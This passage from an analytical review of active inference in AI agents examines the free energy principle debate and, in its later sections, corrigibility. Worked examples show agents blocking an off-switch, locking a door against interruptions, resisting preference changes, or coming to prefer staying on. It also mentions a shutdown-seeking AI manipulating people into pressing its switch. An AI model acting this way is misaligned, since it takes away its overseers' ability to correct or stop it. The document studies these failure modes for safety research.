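where I is the information that the agent expects from the answer, c is the question's cost in tokens or effort, and λ converts cost into information. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly and has no preference for one answer over another.

They meet these conditions with a version of Twenty Questions. A table lists between 25 and 300 items and their attributes, and a language model asks about one attribute at a time to find the hidden item. The remaining candidates are equally likely, so anyone can calculate the uncertainty by counting them. With 100 animals left, asking about an attribute that half of them share provides one bit of information, while asking about one that only ten share provides 0.47 bits on average. If the penalty for asking is 0.6 bits, only the first of these questions is worthwhile.

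Even here, the rule accounts for only the next question. Dutta and colleagues point out that choosing the most informative question each time can fall short of the best strategy for a whole conversation, so they compare the language models with an optimal questioner computed by a program. Outside such games, an assistant rarely has a complete list of what its user might mean, so the proof no longer applies, though the inequality can still guide the assistant.

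### Other hybrids

A patent from VERSES describes a more cautious use of language models than Wen's. In Petersen, Heins and colleagues (2025), *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent*, a user describes the agent's surroundings in plain language. A language model or similar software translates the description into vectors, which are lists of numbers stored in a structured database. The agent then computes expected free energy as a number from a model that uses these vectors. Translation errors are still possible, but they would occur before the agent plans, when a person could compare the result with the description. The patent does not test this design.

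*Orchestrator* (Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a system in which several language-model agents explore a maze together while another agent monitors them and adjusts their instructions. The system succeeded up to 100% of the time over 25 runs in mazes of medium difficulty, and up to 77% of the time in hard ones. Similar agents without the monitoring had a baseline success rate of 11%. The average improvement on medium mazes was about threefold, so the perfect score was probably not typical.

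It is unclear how much of this is due to active inference. Beckenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot get the probabilities needed for free energy out of the language models, so they replace free energy with a score. The score subtracts five equally weighted signs of inefficiency, such as failed moves and backtracking, from a measure of the uncertainty in the agents' messages. A high score is good, whereas an active inference agent lowers its free energy. One of the five signs also seems to be reversed, since, as printed, it gives the maximum penalty to an agent that never returns to a dead end. An operator can easily follow the five signs, but they describe how the agents move, not their beliefs or goals.

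Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, use active inference to model the person their system is talking to. The system, PUMA, keeps a belief about the user's hidden state, such as how anxious or ready to act the user is. A person who has been taking a new medicine for two weeks may be worried about side effects, satisfied, or about to stop, and each calls for a different reply. PUMA predicts how the user would respond to several kinds of reply and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. Luo and colleagues report that, on health counselling benchmarks, PUMA tracked the user's state better and achieved better long-term outcomes than strong language-model systems.

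A supervisor could use a table of such beliefs to ask why the system had taken a patient to be anxious. The goals are more worrying. PUMA's preferences apply to what the user says next, so a patient who says the right words to end the conversation could count as a success, and the system, not the patient, sets which words are right.

PUMA also measures uncertainty differently from the usual formula. It ranks replies higher when they leave little uncertainty about the user's next state, whether or not the system learned anything. Suppose two replies fit the preferences equally well. The first leads to a user state that is certain in advance. The second is an open question that could lead to either of two equally likely states, and the user's answer identifies the right one 80% of the time. Standard expected free energy ranks the open question higher because it provides 0.19 nats of information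 and the first reply provides none. PUMA's formula ranks the first reply higher because it leaves no uncertainty, while the open question leaves 0.50 nats.

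## The dispute over self-evidencing, self-preservation and correction

Wen expects his language-model agents to accept correction from people and to develop strategies for survival. Both predictions rest on self-evidencing, the idea that an agent acts to make its own model come true. Alignment researchers disagree about what follows from that idea and have argued about it largely on the forum LessWrong.

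### Eight objections and a reply

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who trained in physics and writes about the brain and AI safety, accepts that the human cortex predicts incoming sensations and learns from its errors, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. Roman Leventov, who wrote the post on shared models and goal alignment, answered him point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023).

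| Step | Byrnes | Leventov |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. It follows from assuming that a thing keeps itself intact, so people can reason from that assumption directly. | It is a mathematical tool. Scientists test the models they build with it. |
| 2 | It fits bacteria as well as people, so it is a poor place to start explaining human brains. | Generality is its value, for example when discussing future AI whose design nobody knows yet. |
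| 3 | A thermostat is easier to understand as a feedback controller than as a device that "predicts" a steady temperature. | Control theory suits engineered devices but gives an incomplete picture of brains and trained networks. |
| 4 | A lizard that moves between warm and cool spots is easier to understand as a reinforcement learner. | Which algorithm fits the lizard is an empirical matter, and active inference includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. |
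| 5 | The literature blurs real predictions, such as a weather computer's, with the thermostat's so-called predictions. | Byrnes doesn't define the distinction, and philosophers have written about it at length. |
| 6 | Some authors confuse learning within a lifetime with learning by evolution. | Good work on evolution under the principle began to appear only in 2022. |
| 7 | Changing predictions to fit the world and changing the world to fit predictions require different algorithms. | They can be separate parts of a brain, but it is also useful to study the whole they form. |
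| 8 | People can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. | No reply, because Byrnes added this step in December 2024. |

Byrnes compares the free energy principle to Noether's theorem, which links every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. That theorem is also a tautology in his sense, but physicists who try to avoid it end up proving it again. He has yet to find a claim about the brain's algorithms that the free energy principle makes easier to explain.

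As a counterexample, Leventov offered DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish seemed to learn to play the video game Pong. He thought the result would be hard to explain without active inference. A commenter noticed in the data that the neurons returned the ball only about once per rally, which might be luck. Leventov then admitted that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract, and he called the point niche. The example does little to support his case.

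In step 3, Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, if two thermostats must both call for heat, if either one is enough, or if the heater can start only once an hour. He bets that people who think in terms of feedback would answer easily and people who think in terms of predictions would struggle. Leventov didn't answer the questions.

Step 7 is the most technical. After a failed prediction, the observation shows what the agent should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't show which action would have worked, so the agent has to learn that another way. This difference matters less for an agent that, like the heater, already has a model and uses it to compare possible actions.

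Step 8 doesn't apply to the heater either, because its expectations and preferences are in separate tables. The objection does apply to the versions of active inference that build goals into the agent's predictions, which Millidge and colleagues criticised in 2020.

### The principle and the design

Byrnes's objections raise the questions of whether the free energy principle could turn out to be false and whether active inference is a good way to build agents. Experiments can answer the second question whatever the status of the principle.

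The two sides mostly agree on the first question. Byrnes names Friston and Millidge among those who accept that the principle is a tautology, and Friston and colleagues used the phrase "somewhat tautological" in 2025. Leventov says in the comments under his reply that the principle needs no evidence because it is a mathematical tool.

Leventov makes a larger concession in answer to step 5. In its recent form, the principle concerns a system's beliefs about the present, whereas an agent that plans needs beliefs about the future, including its goals. He finds the usual way of getting from one to the other unconvincing and complains that much of the literature "papers over" the gap. He prefers to treat active inference as a theory of agency that is only inspired by the principle. Da Costa and colleagues claim a closer connection. They present active inference as a normative refinement of the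 principle, which they call descriptive.

Leventov also points out that people use "active inference" for two things. One is an architecture for building an agent from a probabilistic model and a preference distribution. The other is a theory of agency that describes the ideal any agent should approach. Engineers can compare the architecture with its rivals on a particular task. Testing the theory would be much harder, and Leventov suggests an experiment might take evolutionary time. He warns that the architecture will always win if agents are judged by the theory, because the two share the same mathematics.

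The charge of tautology undermines any argument that agents are safe because they obey the free energy principle, since on the proponents' account a dangerous animal obeys it too. The charge doesn't count against AXIOM's scores or the heater's arithmetic.

Active inference assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one coherent distribution, but Leventov thinks most cognitive systems cannot. He calls the theory "doomed" in the way that Newtonian mechanics is, so it is still useful.

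### The dark room

It seems that an agent acting to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Critics of the free energy principle call this the dark-room problem.

The problem arises, for example, for a hypothetical animal that can either sit in a dark room, where it always sees darkness, or go to a garden, where it finds food half the time and nothing otherwise. It knows both places well. If it only wants its observations to match its forecasts, it will choose the dark room, where its average surprise is zero, compared with 0.69 nats in the garden.

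The standard answer is that animals have prior expectations about themselves. They expect to be fed and warm, so a long stay in the dark would surprise them. If the animal's preference distribution gives darkness 5%, food 70% and finding nothing 25%, the risk is 3.00 nats for the dark room and 0.18 for the garden, so the animal goes out. If winter is coming and the same species prefers to hibernate, with darkness at 90%, food at 7% and nothing at 3%, the risk becomes 0.11 for the dark room and 2.39 for the garden, so the animal stays in. The options and the formula are the same in both seasons, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from the priors.

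Curiosity does not replace preferences. If the animal preferred all three observations equally, it would choose the garden, because more varied observations lower expected free energy (0.41 nats for the garden, against 1.10 for the alternative). But it would be just as willing to go anywhere else that offered as much variety, however dangerous.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, made the same point to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). Without something to represent preferences, he said, an active inference system would explore a little and then make its surroundings more predictable. The literature's solution is the *fixed prior*, a name he dislikes, which means a belief that evidence cannot change. Evolution fixed in animals the belief that their bodies are warm, so an animal whose body is cooling can't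 get used to being cold, and the mismatch persists until it finds warmth.

### A sympathetic critic

Kulveit thinks that a "physics of intelligent systems" would improve the chances of aligning AI, and he likes active inference as an attempt at one. He compares its unfinished mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were unsure which formulations were equivalent. He also suspects that trying to explain everything with the free energy principle is too ambitious. In a forum discussion some years earlier, he was 60% confident that active inference is a basic design mechanism of the brain, but only 10% confident that Friston's account of where motivation comes from is a complete explanation.

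His view also bears on Byrnes's eighth step. If one mechanism handles both predictions and goals, people should sometimes confuse what they hope for with what they expect, and Kulveit told Filan that this could explain many of the biases psychologists have identified. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend may mistake a stranger for the friend. This confusion makes active inference more plausible as a theory of people, but it would be a fault in a machine whose forecasts an operator has to trust.

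Kulveit considers the equations compatible with reinforcement learning plus some terms for information, and says he likes the active inference view partly for aesthetic reasons. In the earlier forum discussion, a commenter argued that a theory of prediction can be extended to action in several ways, at least one of which exactly reproduces planning for maximum expected utility. The commenter concluded that choosing between the two is a matter of taste.

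This equivalence raises a safety concern. Researchers have long argued that an agent that maximises almost any utility function has instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and keeping itself running. An active inference agent that makes the same choices as a utility maximiser would have these goals too.

### An agent that reads about itself

Leventov goes further and equates pursuing instrumental goals with minimising expected free energy over an agent's whole lifetime. Whatever its preferences, an agent can keep lowering its expected free energy by planning further ahead and carrying out its plans more reliably.

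Leventov also argues that alignment could fail if an advanced agent believes it is a free-energy minimiser. In active inference, an agent's goals are a special kind of belief, and an agent can also have beliefs about what it is. In some situations, the agent might prefer to conform to its belief about itself rather than to the alignment priors its designers gave it. Leaving that belief out of the agent's preferences may not help, because a sufficiently intelligent agent could acquire it by reading the literature on active inference or by working it out unaided.

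Leventov doesn't give enough support for the step from the belief to the danger. A heater that learned that it minimises free energy would still favour "warm" readings, because its free energy depends on table C. The belief describes how the agent chooses but doesn't give it a new outcome to prefer. It becomes dangerous if the agent takes it to mean "I am a thing that persists" and forms a separate preference for persisting. Leventov doubted that the human version of this belief has much content.

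Agents that learn their preferences from experience could take that further step, as those in the frozen lake game learned to seek frisbees or holes. An agent that forms its preferences by counting what it usually observes would come to prefer running without anyone telling it to value its survival, because it would observe itself running at every moment. If it started with one imaginary observation each of "running" and "off", then after 10,000 steps its preferred probability of "off" would be about one in 10,000, which makes being off 9.2 nats worse than running.

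Leventov also suggested, as a possible safeguard, putting people into the boundary between the agent and the world, so that the agent can perceive the world only by talking to them. He had not checked how this compares with earlier proposals for AI systems that only answer questions.

### Correcting facts and correcting goals

An AI system is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it, according to a definition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes from earlier work. Wen claims that the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility. The reasoning seems to be that a correction shows up as a prediction error, and an active inference agent revises its model to reduce such errors.

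Evidence can correct a learning agent's beliefs about the world. If the heater's table A overstates how reliable the thermometer is, enough contrary readings will lead the agent to change the numbers. But its preferences are fixed priors, which drive action only because evidence doesn't change them. An agent that revised its preference for warmth after every cold reading would soon stop heating. The fixed preferences that make an active inference agent pursue its goals therefore also stop it from treating a complaint about those goals as a reason to change them.

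An agent can also remove a prediction error by acting. If a person keeps interrupting a robot, the robot can learn to expect the interruptions or lock the door to prevent them. Both responses make its world more predictable, and the drive to minimise surprise doesn't favour learning over locking the door. Wen's forecast of survival strategies and his hope for corrigibility can therefore follow from the same premise.

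### A robot and its off-switch

Whether an active inference agent resists being switched off depends on its preferences. Suppose a cleaning robot sees its owner walking over to switch it off. It can leave the switch alone, which gives it a 90% chance of being off a moment later. It can block the switch, which cuts that chance to 1%, or it can switch itself off. The robot always sees its own status and the floor, so its choice depends only on risk. The floor has a 90% chance of being clean if the robot stays on and a 20% chance if it goes off.

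| Table C | Risk: leave the switch | Risk: block the switch | Risk: switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running 98%, off 2% | 3.20 | 0.003 | 3.91 |
| Clean floor 90%, dirty floor 10% | 1.13 | 0.0003 | 1.36 |
| Off 98%, running 2% | 0.08 | 3.82 | 0.02 |

When the designer gives shutdown a low preference, the robot blocks the switch, as anyone reading its preferences could predict. The middle row is more troubling because the designer left shutdown out of the preferences, and the robot still blocks the switch, since it can't clean when it is off. An auditor reading those preferences would find two reasonable numbers about the floor and nothing about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) credits the general observation to Omohundro, who in 2008 identified self-preservation as a goal that follows from most other goals.

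The designer could go further and leave the "off" state out of the robot's *model*. The robot would then predict the same results whether or not it blocked the switch, so it would have no reason to interfere. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) lists this kind of ignorance as one known route to corrigibility. This approach suits a simple robot with a fixed model, but an agent that learns its own structure, as the roadmap by Da Costa and colleagues proposes, could discover what the switch does and would be in the middle row.

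If shutdown is preferred, the robot presses the switch itself and never cleans anything. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defends a version of this design as a safety measure. Such a system has little use for resources, and if it escaped human control it would shut down instead of doing harm. The known difficulty is that a system without access to its own switch may manipulate people into pressing it, though Goldstein argues that this is not so serious.

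The owner wants the robot to shut down when she asks, work when she doesn't, and do nothing to prevent or provoke the request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states nearly the same requirements for AI in general, and no row of the table meets them.

A designer could come closer by writing two tables, one with "off" at 98% for after a request and one with "running" at 98% for all other times. If the robot obeys, its risk is 0.02 nats in either case, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage a request. This resembles another route on the list, which is to make an agent indifferent to oversight. But if the designer adds the preference for a clean floor to the second table, the two risks differ, and the robot again has a reason to influence whether she asks. The robot would also have to recognise a request.

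Some pessimism about shutdown may come from leaving requests out of the analysis. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a theorem about agents that tamper with their off-switches describes agents nobody has yet asked to stop. An agent that cares about human preferences would distinguish a history in which it defied an order from one in which it didn't. The robot in the middle row sees no difference because its table covers only the floor. The paper concedes that its argument does not reassure us about an agent that cares little about what people want.

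### Uncertainty about what people want

The remaining route on the list is uncertainty, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has championed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell study a robot that can disable its off-switch and act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the robot knows that its estimate of the person's wishes may be wrong, and the person knows her own wishes and acts on them, then waiting is its best choice, because she will stop only the actions she would dislike.

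The robot in the table has no such doubt, because its designer fixed what counts as a good outcome. It therefore treats the owner's attempt to switch it off as an obstacle, whereas the uncertain robot treats it as evidence about which outcomes are good.

Active inference can include this uncertainty without new mathematics. The designer makes the owner's wish a hidden state, such as "wants the floor cleaned" or "wants quiet", and writes a table C that assigns 99% probability to "the owner is pleased". Suppose the robot is 60% sure that she wants cleaning and expects her to make the right decision about the switch 95% of the time. It then has a 60% chance of pleasing her if it blocks the switch and cleans, and a 95% chance if it leaves the decision to her, so it leaves the switch alone.

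If the robot becomes 98% sure that she wants cleaning, however, blocking the switch looks better than relying on someone who errs one time in twenty. The robot therefore defers only until it trusts its own judgement more than hers. Curiosity doesn't change this, because as long as the robot can read her reaction, it will learn what she wanted whether it watches her decide or watches her afterwards.

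Uncertainty can also fail to keep an agent open to correction when the human is fully rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the agent may still have reason to disable its off-switch if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, a robot might notice a leak in the ceiling and carry its owner's laptop out of the study. If she hasn't seen the leak, she would reasonably stop the robot, so it can serve her better by preventing her from doing so.

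This design still has a fixed preference, though a better one, for a pleased owner. A robot that judged her mood by her face might learn to make her smile without pleasing her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* calls for incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty. An agent with incomplete preferences does not rank some pairs of outcomes. A single table C can't express that, because any two probabilities are either equal or one is larger.

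### Changes an agent makes to itself

A later paper, *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026), presents resistance to change as a safety feature. It considers an active inference agent that can rewrite its own model, an ability that many researchers fear could lead to a runaway increase in capability. Buteau argues that large changes would score poorly by the agent's own measure. If the agent alters how it perceives, it cannot easily predict what its successor will observe, so ambiguity rises. If it alters its preferences, it predicts that its successor will act against its current ones, so risk rises. Under his assumptions, the increases in ambiguity and risk both grow at least with the square of the size of the change.

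The heater illustrates the increase in risk. Swapping the two numbers in its table C would make it wait after a "cold" reading. Under its present table, waiting scores 1.22 nats worse than heating, so the heater would not choose the swap.

Buteau simulated agents with 3 to 12 hidden states. Changes to preferences carried the largest predicted risk, by a factor of about ten. He did not test whether an agent would avoid the high-risk changes and leaves this as an open problem. An agent that expects to fail at its goals also resists changes less. AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence, accepted *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* after peer review.

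Buteau acknowledges that an agent with bad preferences resists better ones just as strongly, so people have to correct it from outside. His theorem doesn't cover changes that other people make, but an agent could score those changes too. If the heater could foresee its designer swapping the two numbers, and could lock its cover, locking it would score 1.22 nats better.
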